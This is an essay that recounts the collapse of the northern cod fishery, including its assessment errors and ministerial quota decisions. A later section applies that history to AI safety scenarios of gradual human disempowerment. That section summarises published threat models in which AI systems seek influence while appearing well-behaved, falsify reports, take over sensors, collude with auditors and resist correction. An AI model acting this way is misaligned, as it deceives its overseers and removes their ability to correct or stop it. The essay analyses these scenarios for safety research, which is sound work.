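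A *stock* is a population of fish that managers treat as one unit. The northern cod stock lives off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, in three areas that fisheries officials call 2J, 3K and 3L. Area 3L includes the northern Grand Banks, shallow fishing grounds that were once very rich. In a *stock assessment*, scientists estimate how many fish there are and what share of them fishing removes. Scientists at Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans used these assessments to advise the fisheries minister, who then set a *total allowable catch*, or quota, which was the weight of fish the fleets could take that year.

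### A recovery that owed much to luck

In the century before 1950, fishermen caught about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year, according to Emery's *The Northern Cod Crisis* (1992), a briefing paper for the Canadian Parliament. Then foreign factory trawlers arrived, and in 1968 the catch reached about 810,000 tonnes. Canadian boats took only about 120,000 tonnes of it, according to *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (1991), by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, three scientists in the department. An international commission introduced quotas in 1973 but set them too high to limit the catch. In 1974 the quota was 657,000 tonnes, and the fleets caught about 372,000. *Assessment of Northern (2J3KL) Cod*, a later official report, puts the whole stock at about 3 million tonnes in the early 1960s and half a million by the late 1970s.

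On 1 January 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast and sharply reduced the foreign share. The department came to manage the stock by a target called F0.1, the rate of fishing at which one more unit of fishing adds only a tenth as much to the long-run yield from a young fish as the first unit did. For northern cod, this meant taking about 16 per cent of the fishable stock each year. Until 1983 the department aimed lower so that the spawning stock (the fish old enough to breed) could grow back to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes. It then concluded that the stock had reached this range and raised the rate to F0.1.

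Quotas rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984. A federal task force under Michael Kirby, appointed in 1982, projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987. Companies borrowed heavily to buy trawlers and build processing plants.

The stock was in fact growing, and Baird and colleagues later estimated that it had increased about two and a half times between the mid-1970s and 1984. But the fleets were taking far more of it than the department believed. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) found that the fishing rate since 1977 had been at least double the target. The stock had grown anyway because several good years of breeding had supplied plenty of young fish. The department had in effect credited its own management for this growth, and it had no reason to notice the mistake until breeding worsened. The fish born in 1983 and 1984 turned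 out to be among the weakest year classes on record.

### Complaints from the shore

Newfoundland had two cod fisheries. Inshore crews set traps and nets from small boats in summer, when the cod came to the coast to feed. Offshore trawlers fished mainly in winter, when the cod gathered in dense schools to spawn near the edge of the continental shelf. By Emery's figures, the inshore catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000. Inshore fishermen concluded that the trawlers were catching the cod before the fish could reach the coast.

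Another possible explanation was that cold water was keeping the cod away from the coast. There was some reason to believe this, because inshore fisheries had failed before, sometimes for several years in a row, without any lasting decline in the stock.

An association of inshore fishermen asked three biologists at Memorial University of Newfoundland, Derek Keats, Donald Steele and John Green, to look into the matter. In their 1986 review, they argued that the department had overestimated the stock and underestimated the rate of fishing, and that offshore fishing was to blame for the poor inshore catches. The department's scientists rejected the review. The government then appointed a task group under Lee Alverson, an American fisheries scientist, which reported in 1987. The group accepted that fishing had exceeded the target but still believed that the stock had grown a good deal since 1977.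 Its estimate and the department's both proved much too high. In January 1989 federal scientists put the stock at about two-thirds of what either had estimated.

Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium* says that the government ignored warnings from inshore fishers and university scientists. That is closer to the truth than the claim that it ignored its own experts, but the warnings were less clear at the time than they look now. Inshore catches recovered to 101,000 tonnes in 1988 and 113,000 in 1990, the same as in 1982. The recovery may have been an illusion, because fishermen were using more gear, but anyone looking only at the catch figures would have thought the trouble had passed. The fishermen were also arguing with the trawler companies over who should get the cod, which made it easy to dismiss their warnings as self-interested.

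It was still a mistake to discount it so heavily. The assessments used catch rates from the offshore trawlers and made no comparable use of inshore ones. At public hearings in 1989, Harris repeatedly heard inshore fishermen say "we told them so, but they wouldn't listen". The report concluded that the department might have treated their scepticism as a warning if it had been less committed to believing that its strategy was working.

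### When the minister overruled the advice

In autumn 1988 the department's scientists realised they had overestimated the stock. They confirmed this early in 1989, with a full year's data, and calculated that fishing at F0.1 would allow a catch of only 125,000 tonnes that year, less than half the previous quota. On 8 February 1989 the fisheries minister, Tom Siddon, set a provisional quota of 235,000 tonnes. The stated aim, which Emery quotes, was to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". Four days later the government appointed a review panel under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University.

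The table below compares the advice with the decisions. The advice, quotas and catches come from the department's *Report on the Status of Groundfish Stocks in the Canadian Northwest Atlantic* (1993), except the 1989 advice, which comes from Baird and colleagues. The stock estimates come from Baird and colleagues, Emery, and *An Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL* (Bishop, Murphy and colleagues, 1993). All figures are in thousands of tonnes unless marked otherwise.

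| Year | Scientific advice | Quota | Catch | Size of the stock, as estimated then and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 266 | 266 | 252 | 1,500, later cut to about 900 |
| 1987 | 266 | 256 | 235 | – |
| 1988 | 293 | 266 | 269 | – |
| 1989 | 125 | 235 | 253 | – |
| 1990 | No figure | 199 | 219 | – |
| 1991 | 100–215 | 190 | About 170 | Over 1,000 in spring 1991; 940 million fish by the 1992 assessment, 470 million by that of 1993 |
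| 1992 | 185, then "lowest possible" | 120, then closed | 44 | 520–640, later cut to 108–210 |

(The 1986 estimates count fish aged four and over, and the others count fish aged three and over.)

Through 1988, ministers kept the quota at or below the level scientists advised. That year it was 27,000 tonnes below. The clearest breach came in 1989, when the quota was nearly twice the advised level.

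Harris's final report, in February 1990, put the fishing mortality rate at 0.45 or higher and called for an immediate cut to 0.30 or less, and then to 0.20 as soon as possible. Allowing for natural deaths at the usual assumed rate, a fishing mortality of 0.45 means boats take about a third of the fish each year, 0.30 means about 24 per cent, and 0.20 about 16 per cent. If the stock was the same size in 1990 as in 1989, the first cut would have reduced the catch from 253,000 tonnes to about 180,000, and the second to about 126,000.

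On 30 March 1990 the minister accepted the report's "basic principles" but rejected a further cut in that year's quota because of "the additional hardships it would produce in 1990", according to a government document that Emery quotes. The quota stayed at 199,000 tonnes and the fleets caught 219,000. Harris had warned of a potentially very serious decline if catches continued at recent levels. But the report also described the stock as facing no immediate threat to its survival, which a minister could take as a reason to wait.

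Canada did not control the whole stock either. About 3 to 5 per cent of it was usually outside the 200-mile limit, on a part of the Grand Banks called the Nose. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which regulated fishing there, had banned cod fishing on the Nose since 1986, but members could lodge an objection and keep fishing, as the European Community did. By Canada's estimate, foreign boats caught about 48,900 tonnes in 1991, more than a quarter of the total catch. Spanish or Portuguese boats might catch any cod that Canadian boats left in the water, so this part of the problem was a commons dilemma between states.

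### From optimism to closure in little over a year

The autumn survey of 1990 found far fewer cod than usual in the northernmost area, 2J, but numbers in 3K and 3L were among the highest on record. Scientists took this to mean that the fish had moved south. Across the whole region, the survey caught about 50 fish per tow, the same as its average since 1978. The spring assessment of 1991 therefore put the stock at more than a million tonnes, and the scientists looked forward to the growth of two apparently strong year classes, born in 1986 and 1987. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, a scientific summary from about this time, predicted that the stock would grow further if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes.

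The optimism ended within months. Trawlers found hardly any cod in 2J and northern 3K, and inshore crews landed only 60,000 tonnes in 1991, about half their allowance. That autumn's survey caught 33 fish per tow. The weight per tow fell more sharply than the number of fish, by more than half according to Bishop and colleagues, probably because older, heavier fish had declined the most. In January 1992 the scientists advised a lower catch.

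On 24 February 1992 the government cut the quota from 185,000 to 120,000 tonnes and in effect ended the winter trawler season, which affected as many as 8,000 jobs. Canada then asked NAFO's scientists to check its figures. At a special meeting from 1 to 4 June, they agreed that the stock was at or near its lowest recorded level but could not say why. They suggested treating 50,000 tonnes as the F0.1 catch for the year. The department's advisory committee now recommended the lowest possible catch.

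On 1 July the new fisheries minister, John Crosbie, faced an angry crowd at Bay Bulls, near St John's. He told them he hadn't taken the fish, an answer that gave The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?* (2022) its title. The next day he announced a two-year moratorium on commercial fishing for northern cod, which ended up lasting 32 years. About 19,000 fishermen and plant workers needed emergency payments, initially of at least $225 a week. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador estimates that about 30,000 people in the province lost work. The autumn survey, after several months with very little fishing, caught 9 fish per tow.

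### How the assessment went wrong

Fisheries scientists can estimate the past size of a stock fairly well once most of the fish are dead. For each group of cod born in the same year, they add the number caught at each age to an estimate of natural deaths, which the department assumed to be about 18 per cent of the survivors each year. The total gives the group's original size.

The method is much less reliable for fish that are still in the sea, because nobody yet knows how many will be caught. The scientists have to judge what share of the stock the fleet is taking, and if they get that share wrong, their estimate of the stock is wrong too. A catch of 250,000 tonnes means a stock of 1.5 million tonnes if the fleet is taking a sixth of it, but only 750,000 tonnes if the fleet is taking a third.

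The department based that judgement on two measures of changes in cod numbers. One was how much the trawlers caught for a given amount of fishing. The other was the department's own autumn survey, in which a research ship made tows at randomly chosen places. Baird and colleagues report that the survey always gave the lower estimate. The scientists usually settled on a figure about midway between the two, though they had no particular reason to weight them equally.

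The trawlers' catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, but part of that increase probably came from a more efficient fleet rather than a larger stock. The 1984 and 1985 survey estimates were low, but the water near the sea floor was the coldest since the surveys began. Some flatfish that hardly anybody fished for also declined in those surveys, which suggested that the surveys had missed fish because of the cold. The 1986 survey produced a very high estimate, much closer to what the trawlers were reporting, and the 1987 assessment relied on it heavily.

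A more rigorous method introduced in 1988 showed that the scientists had been right to distrust the two low surveys but wrong to trust the high one. With fewer than ten years of surveys, a single number could change the whole assessment. The difficulty of finding a trend in noisy data did especially serious harm in this case.

Catch rates can stay high in a shrinking stock because cod gather in schools. If a stock falls from ten schools to five of the same size and density, a captain who can find one with sonar will catch as much per hour as before. Bishop and colleagues describe acoustic measurements of migrating cod that fit this pattern. Between 1990 and 1992 the density of fish inside the schools hardly changed, while the volume of the schools shrank sharply, especially in the first year.

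Those measurements come from the collapse itself, and nobody has equally direct ones for the mid-1980s. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, questioned whether trust in catch rates was a major cause, and pointed out that researchers had not tested all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the data. Dropping the catch rates would not have solved everything. Scientists had stopped using them by 1993, yet that year's assessment still halved the previous year's estimate of the number of fish in 1991. Each new year of data tended to show that earlier estimates had been too high.

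Overly optimistic yearly assessments led directly to high quotas. Longer-term forecasts, also too optimistic, encouraged people to buy boats and build plants, and this investment later made it harder to reduce the catch. Harris observed that everyone who receives a licence or a loan expects enough fish to justify it.

### Overfishing, cold water and suppressed science

The quotas were too high because the science was weak, but researchers still disagree about what killed the fish. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers, in *What Can Be Learned from the Collapse of a Renewable Resource?* (1994), attributed the collapse to overfishing alone. They rejected environmental explanations, arguing that cod had survived earlier periods of equally cold water.

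The department has always given more weight to natural causes. It reported in 1993 that ice and cold water off Newfoundland in 1991 and 1992 were among the worst ever recorded. Several other fish species had also declined, including some that were only lightly fished. By 1991 more than 60 per cent of the cod were dying each year, although Canadian boats were not fishing any harder. Capelin, the cod's main food, collapsed that year. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality among older cod peaked at 2.5 around 1992–94, a rate that would kill more than nine in ten within a year.

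These estimates depend on accurate catch records. If a crew throws small dead cod overboard without reporting them, scientists can mistake those fish for natural deaths. In its 1993 report, the department accepted that misreporting, dumping and discarding had been major problems since at least 1985, and that nobody had measured them. The latest model is designed to account for unreported catches. The role of overfishing remains disputed. The Independent describes a 2019 study in which George Rose and Carl Walters argued that the department still underestimates it.

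The two causes are compatible, since a stock that fishing has already reduced has fewer fish to lose in a bad year. By a rough calculation, the fleets would have left about 220,000 tonnes more cod in the sea if they had taken 125,000 tonnes in each of 1989 and 1990. That is more than Bishop and colleagues' estimate of the entire stock in 1992. Many of the spared fish would have died of other causes, especially if the cold killed as many as the department thinks, so the lower quota might have made the collapse less severe without preventing it.

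Hutchings, Walters and Richard Haedrich made a more serious charge in *Is Scientific Inquiry Incompatible with Government Information Control?* (1997), that officials had suppressed the science. They argued that the way the department linked research to management had played down uncertainty and hidden legitimate disagreements between scientists, whether or not anyone intended it. One of their examples was Myers, whom the department reprimanded after he told a newspaper in 1995 that the cod had collapsed simply because of overfishing. Department scientists rejected the charge in the same journal and defended the assessment process. Bishop and Shelton, in *A narrative of NAFO Divs. 2J3KL cod assessments from extension of jurisdiction to moratorium* (1997), gave the department's own history of the assessments, which they presented as "not a statement of advocacy but of fact".

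The evidence for a deliberate cover-up before the collapse is weak. The reprimand came three years after the fishery closed, and Baird and colleagues openly described the department's mistakes in 1991, when cod fishing was still under way. The milder form of the charge is more persuasive, because a minister who is given one agreed number, midway between two contradictory measures, cannot see how uncertain the scientists are. The official advice misled the minister by conveying too little doubt, without the involvement of anyone with an interest in manufacturing it.

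### Five questions, four dates

The five diagnostic questions give different answers as the decline progressed.

| | About 1982 | 1986 | 1989 | Spring 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a usable signal? | Hardly: the stock was still growing | Yes, but a disputed one | Yes: the official assessment | A mixed one: few cod in the north, an average survey overall |
| Who held it? | Nobody clearly did | Inshore fishermen and a few biologists | The department and the minister | Department scientists and fishing crews |
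| Did they have power? | – | No | Yes | Only through their advice |
| Did they know that others saw it too? | – | Yes, among themselves | Yes: the advice was public | There was no agreed view to share |
| What would acting alone have cost? | A minister would have refused fish to a growing industry | A fisherman would have lost income and left the cod to the trawlers | A minister would have cut thousands of jobs, with foreign boats still fishing | Much the same as in 1989 |

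The failure in 1982 was a fairly innocent failure of perception. The stock was rising, as expected after a decade of overfishing, and only a better estimate of the fishing rate could have shown that the fleets were taking too much. The investors, like the players in Moxnes's simulated fishery, built too large a fleet because they misread the system. They were risking their own money and their banks' money, which is good evidence that they believed the forecasts.

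By 1986 some people had perceived the problem, but they did not set the quota. The department heard their warning and sincerely disbelieved it. In 1987 its scientists advised a higher catch for the following year, which they would probably not have done if they had privately agreed with the critics. This was still a failure to perceive, but it was harder to excuse than in 1982 because a serious outside review had now identified the mistake.

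In 1989 the main failure shifted from scientific error to short-term incentives. The scientists had corrected most of their error, and the minister had their figures, but he set the quota nearly twice as high to protect jobs. This does not quite count as a chosen decline, because his officials told him that 235,000 tonnes would keep the stock about level. March 1990 is a stronger case. By then Harris had forecast a serious decline at recent catch levels, and the minister weighed that forecast against a year of hardship before rejecting the cut. Even so, nobody had forecast a decline nearly as severe as the one that followed.

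In spring 1991, the problem was again a failure to perceive. The quota of 190,000 tonnes was within the range that scientists had advised. After the autumn survey, the government closed the fishery within about six months of the January advice, much faster than would be expected from its record in 1989 and 1990. This may be partly because a closure would now take few jobs, since crews could no longer find many fish. By mid-May 1992 Canadian boats had caught about 14,400 tonnes, compared with 41,700 by the same time the year before.

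A very rough calculation suggests that misperception did at least as much damage as the minister's refusal to act. If the scientists' advice for 1986–88 was too high by the same proportion as their estimate of the 1986 stock, the correct advice would have been about 160,000 to 175,000 tonnes a year. Over those three years, the fleets caught a total of about 260,000 tonnes more than that, with scientific approval. In 1989 and 1990, against scientific advice, they caught a total of about 220,000 tonnes more than they would have at 125,000 tonnes a year. The calculation leaves out the excess catches before 1986.

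The two failures also made each other worse. Years of mistaken optimism had let the industry grow until it could not shrink without mass unemployment, so scientists reached the correct assessment when acting on it would do the most economic harm. They had also just admitted being badly wrong, which probably made them less persuasive.

### The fishery reopens

On 26 June 2024 the Government of Canada (2024) announced the end of the moratorium and set a Canadian commercial quota of 18,000 tonnes. Small inshore fisheries had continued in most years since 1992, most recently as a "stewardship fishery". *Canada's fisheries minister ignored staff cod advice, court documents reveal* (Dean-Simmons, 2024) quotes a memo in which officials recommended keeping the stewardship fishery, with a limit of 13,000 tonnes. National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery* reports that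 political advisers in Fisheries Minister Diane Lebouthillier's office argued that reopening would be "politically a victory".

The advice was less one-sided than these headlines suggest. According to a CBC/Radio-Canada story republished by Saving Seafood (2024), a briefing note advised against higher quotas and the return of large offshore boats but gave the minister some assurances about lifting the moratorium. The minister defended the decision in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), arguing that coastal communities would benefit most because inshore and Indigenous fishers received over 90 per cent of the quota. The conservation group Oceans North, in *Northern Cod Decision Repeats Mistakes of the Past* (2024), objected to letting Canadian and European trawlers fish a stock that was still far from healthy.

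As in 1989, a minister set a quota above what officials recommended, for reasons of politics and livelihood. But the stakes were much smaller. The quota exceeded the advice by 5,000 tonnes, about 1.5 per cent of the spawning stock in 2024. In 1989 the gap was 110,000 tonnes, more than a quarter of the spawning stock that Emery gives for 1988.

The moratorium could end partly because the department had changed how it judges the stock. It classes a stock as "critical" when the spawning stock is below a *limit reference point*, the level below which it expects serious harm to the stock's ability to reproduce. It had previously based the limit for northern cod on the average spawning stock of the 1980s. In 2023 it approved a new assessment model that used data back to 1954, and it now sets the limit at 40 per cent of the spawning stock that would support the largest sustainable catch. In 2022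 the stock was officially critical, as it had been for three decades. The latest assessment puts the spawning stock for that year at 284,000 tonnes, which is 1.2 times the new limit.

A longer record and a better model are good reasons to revise a limit, but Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that repeated downward revisions have made the stock's status seem to improve more than the amount of fish justifies. Something like a shifting baseline can therefore arise in a government formula even when everyone involved still has the old figures.

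The same assessment also estimates that the spawning stock grew from 338,000 tonnes at the start of 2024 to 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026. It gives a 70 per cent chance that the stock is in the "healthy" zone, which begins at twice the limit. Based on this, the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). Oceans North (2026) again objected, noting that the government had also expanded recreational fishing a month earlier.

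The assessment still has to deal with conflicting measurements. Fishermen have returned fewer tags from marked cod than the department expected given the larger catches, and nobody knows why. For now, the scientists have dropped all tagging data since 2020. The tags implied that boats were taking a smaller share of the stock, and therefore that the stock was larger, so leaving them out should make the estimate more cautious, if it changes it at all. That likely effect differs from the effect of how the awkward surveys of 1984 and 1985 were treated, though the decision may look similar.

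The larger safeguard is that boats now take only a small part of the stock. Fishing mortality was about 0.04 in 2025, less than a tenth of Harris's figure for the late 1980s. The new quota and other catches together would bring total removals to roughly 64,000 tonnes a year. At that level, the assessment gives a 44 per cent chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, compared with 21 per cent if nobody fished. It puts the chance of a return to the critical zone by then at 5 per cent.

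## Which failure the gradual AI disempowerment stories describe

The documents on the northern cod show who knew what, and in which year. Gradual disempowerment has no such record, because it is a hypothesis about the future. A small set of scenarios and arguments, mostly by AI safety researchers, describes how people might lose control to AI a little at a time. As with the cod, it helps to ask who notices the loss, when they notice it, and what stops them from acting.

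### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control just because firms, governments and individuals keep replacing people with machines that do the same work better or more cheaply. No AI system would have to seek power. This differs from the sudden event that researchers who worry about AI often picture, in which a system deceives its makers and seizes power.

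The argument begins with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems cannot run without people. Employers need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, which limits the harm it can do.

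If AI takes over the work, these systems no longer depend on people. A company that lets AI make its decisions outcompetes one that waits for human approval. As wages shrink, households have less to spend, and firms have less reason to produce what households want. The state draws more of its revenue from AI profits and less from citizens' pay, so it loses little by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the *rentier state*, a government funded by oil money instead of taxes, which therefore depends less on its people. Automated police and soldiers would also remove an old check on rulers, the risk that their own forces will disobey.

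The loss could come in two degrees. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable or grow richer, but they direct a shrinking share of what the economy and the state do. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

### A loss that nobody can date

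The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar loss six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). Its first part concerns the gap between what people want and what they can measure. A police force may want to prevent crime, but it is easier to reduce the number of crimes that people report. Trial and error works well on reported crimes because every attempt produces a number, and machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error. Christiano expects it to make companies better at earning profits, police better at making people feel safe, and politicians better at seeming to solve problems. At first, people notice when a measure has gone wrong and correct it. Eventually this becomes too hard, and they hand the job to machines that pursue some other easy measure.

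In this story, many members of the public have a "vague sense that something has gone wrong" and may push for poorly aimed reforms. Intellectual elites cannot tell whether things are going well, since people are getting richer. Some governments slow AI down, but they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". There may never be a "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

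Both failures are present in these stories from early on. The governments that slow down and fall behind are in a commons dilemma. The elites' doubt is a failure to perceive, insofar as they could have acted but misread what they saw. The lack of a moment of consensus also matters in itself, because without one people's worries never become common knowledge. In the marsh example, by contrast, the silting became common knowledge when the biologist read the letter aloud.

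The second part of the essay describes a more abrupt ending. Some AI systems come to seek influence, behave well for as long as that helps them gain it, and stop once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. Christiano expects people to understand this danger in general terms but struggle to estimate how large the risk is. Safeguards may also be expensive, so people may wait for a clear warning. If they are good at catching small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one to warn them. Like most of Barrett and Dannenberg's players, they face threshold uncertainty.

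### Why the loss might become permanent

Christiano's essay left it unclear why people would not eventually put things right. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, proposed five mechanisms that could make the loss permanent:

1. Short-term incentives and collective action. Companies and politicians who give up AI lose ground to those who keep it, so each goes on using it even if all would be better off with less.
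2. Regulatory capture. People who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them.
3. Genuine ambiguity. For a while people are better off, and the good news comes with figures while the doubts do not.
4. Dependency and deskilling. Society can no longer switch the systems off without something close to collapse, and people have lost the skills they would need to replace them.
5. Opposition. The AI systems resist correction, either by making everything look fine or by working against the people who want to change them.

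Clarke writes that the first three can operate even though the long-term harm is apparent "at least to some people". The first is a commons dilemma and regulatory capture is a form of elite insulation, but genuine ambiguity is a failure to perceive wherever it affects people with power, so not all three are failures to coordinate. Clarke's human precedent for misleading figures is CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that influences officers' promotion and pay. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80 per cent, while officers interviewed put the real fall at about 40 per cent.

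If people see the problem and agree about it but cannot live without the machines, they lack the means to solve it, so dependency is neither a failure to perceive nor a failure to coordinate. Opposition by an AI system is harder to classify because its effect depends on the method. A system that improves every indicator until nobody suspects trouble causes a failure to perceive, whereas one that cuts off its opponents' funding takes away their means to solve the problem.

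Clarke also looked for historical cases of the same mechanisms. Climate change illustrates the first three. Power companies that stopped burning fossil fuels would have lost business to their rivals, five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union from 2010, and scientists did not agree until the 1990s that humans were causing the change. The spread of farming illustrates competition and dependency. Farming communities outnumbered and displaced hunter-gatherers even though, by Clarke's account, farming made people less healthy. After some generations, farming communities had too many people to feed by hunting and gathering, and had probably forgotten some of the skills.

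The colonisation of New Zealand is the case closest to Christiano's story. In 1769 Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had much of the power over the country's future. Each tribe had a strong reason to trade land for British guns, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. The trade made Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

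Clarke says this reasoning from precedent is far from decisive. In all three cases, people either failed to change course or changed course too late to prevent lasting damage. A fair sample would include successes, such as the agreement to stop using CFCs.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah liked the New Zealand comparison but weighted the mechanisms differently. In a comment on Clarke's essay, he named dependency and opposition as the main reasons to expect a permanent loss, with the other three relevant but less important. If he is right, people act late because of competition and ambiguity, and acting late fails because they lack the means to reverse the loss.

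### Certainty that comes too late

Two more detailed stories appeared within a week of each other in spring 2021. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote the earlier one in several versions to show that the ending need not depend on who takes which step. The first version, labeled 1a in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), runs as follows.

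1. Companies adopt software that manages their staff and business decisions. Those that don't adopt it fall behind, so nearly all of them do.
2. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another. Eventually this "production web" can run without any help from outside.
3. The companies sell people a wealth of cheap goods. They also switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a useful paper trail.
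4. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether they are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The courts can do little, because they look for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well.
5. People finally realise "with collective certainty" that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then the factories are too well defended, and too necessary to daily life, for anyone to stop them.
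6. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

Version 1c gives the authorities a better chance of seeing what is happening. Banks automate and keep up with the flow of money, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies spend it and how society will benefit. Then some countries relax their rules to attract production-web companies, and their economies boom. Countries with stricter rules "end up loosening their regulatory stance, or fall behind in significance". Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but a government could do that only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The ending is the same as in 1a.

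Regulators have more information in 1c than in 1a, and some people understand enough to demand a shutdown, but competition between countries prevents one. This suggests that the main failure in Critch's story is one of coordination. The comparison is imperfect, since the boards are as unsure in 1c as in 1a and Critch chose both endings. But in a later version by Critch and Stuart Russell, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, the failure is again one of coordination, with people "not able to collectively agree upon when and how much to slow down".

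In both versions people do perceive the loss in the end. What they lack by then is any means of reversing it.

The order changes when events move faster. In version 1d, where automated organisations come to dominate the economy within about a year, the failure to perceive comes first. Initially, only well-connected executives and some government agencies notice how much of the economy these organisations influence. Almost everyone else reads cheerful news that the organisations have selected, and worried officials act slowly because everything seems to be getting better. This loss takes little more than a year, however, so it is hardly a slow decline.

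### Warnings that stop meaning anything

A week after Critch's story, Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which people are frightened early. AI systems come to run factories, investments and much of military planning, and their first mistakes are obvious. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city if they can corrupt the communications to make the city look safe. People respond sensibly by adding sensors, auditing the auditors and penalising the systems whenever they discover a fraud.

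People understand less and less of what the machines are doing. Many find this very frightening, and they still know enough to shut everything down. But a shutdown "could not be done unilaterally without resigning yourself to military irrelevance". The Americans have good forecasts of what would happen if they stopped and the Chinese did not. They are also getting beautiful new homes and excellent products, and so far it isn't clear what the harm is.

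This stage is mainly a failure to coordinate, judging by the five diagnostic questions. People with power have a usable signal and know that others see it too. The obstacle is that acting alone would put them at a disadvantage.

Perception fails later. For a time, watchdogs can explain why a development is dangerous, and their warnings lead to real changes. But "eventually we can't tell real scary stories from bogus scary stories". Some AI auditors always report no problem, while others, which people have trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in a way anyone would understand.

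A warning that never varies is useless, however clever its source. If one factory in a hundred is secretly making weapons, and an inspector flags all of those along with 5 per cent of the harmless ones, about one flag in six is correct. If the inspector flags every factory, only one flag in a hundred is correct, and people learn nothing they didn't already know. In the story, people grow numb to the warnings. Finally the machines take over the sensors and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while every report still shows that all is well.

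Christiano deliberately assumed that AI would be harder to control than he expected and that society would handle it more competently, so he did not offer this story as a forecast. He also thought the story would be much less frightening if the changes came more slowly, because people would have more time to solve the problems.

### Coordination or alignment?

In Christiano's title, *alignment* means getting an AI system to try to do what its users want. Shah commented that the story seemed quite similar to Critch's, except that Critch presented the disaster more as a failure of coordination and Christiano more as a failure of alignment. Shah thought that each failure made such a story much more plausible, and that the story would no longer be very plausible if people could eliminate either one or make it much less severe.

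Critch agreed enthusiastically, and complained that researchers too often heard his case for working on coordination as a case against working on alignment. He and Christiano argued at length in the comments on the production-web story. Christiano asked why an AI chief executive that served its shareholders would not tell the board where things were heading. He thought that if each system were well aligned with its own users, the problems in the story would basically be solved.

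Critch answered that boards would hold such meetings at first, but would then find that the meetings slowed the company down and tell the AI to carry on without them because their rivals were doing the same. Every board would wish the others would stop. This is a commons dilemma, and the failure to coordinate directly produces a failure to perceive, since each board knows less about what its own company is doing. The two men eventually agreed broadly that alignment and cooperation both mattered, but they still differed over where new researchers should put their effort.

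The distinction between perceiving and coordinating still matters when alignment is taken into account. In Christiano's second story, poor alignment blinds people because the machines have learned to keep trouble out of the reports. Kulveit and colleagues, however, argue that people could lose control even if every AI system faithfully followed its instructions, because the instructions would come from companies and states that no longer needed people. If they are right, the failure to coordinate would remain after alignment was solved, and would be enough to cause that loss of control.

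### Would people notice and coordinate?

Kulveit and colleagues raise this question and answer "Not necessarily". The reason they then give concerns coordination. Pressure on one part of society spreads to the others, so people cannot easily use one part to protect another. For example, people might use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers will spend money to change policy and public opinion, and those changes will make the companies still richer and more influential.

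Several of their other reasons also concern coordination. Firms compete with each other, and so do states. Any rule that limits AI also limits its benefits, and the more benefits are lost, the stronger the temptation to evade the rule. If only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least control.

Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to rely on a state that no longer needs them.

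Kulveit and colleagues give separate reasons why people might not notice. One is that prosperity can hide a loss of influence. Suppose people direct the whole economy at first, but their share falls by 5 per cent a year while the economy grows by 10 per cent a year. The part they direct still grows by 4.5 per cent a year, so anyone who looked only at incomes would see steady growth. After 40 years, that part is almost six times as large as at the start, but it makes up only 13 per cent of the economy.

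Wages might be misleading too. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. The fishing households' catch was misleading in much the same way, because it stayed at 80 tonnes a year until their lake was nearly empty.

People also have little to compare the present with. The influence they have simply because society needs them is "hard to recognize because we have never seen its absence". An early survey can correct a shifting baseline, but nobody has yet surveyed human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that could start such a survey, such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation.

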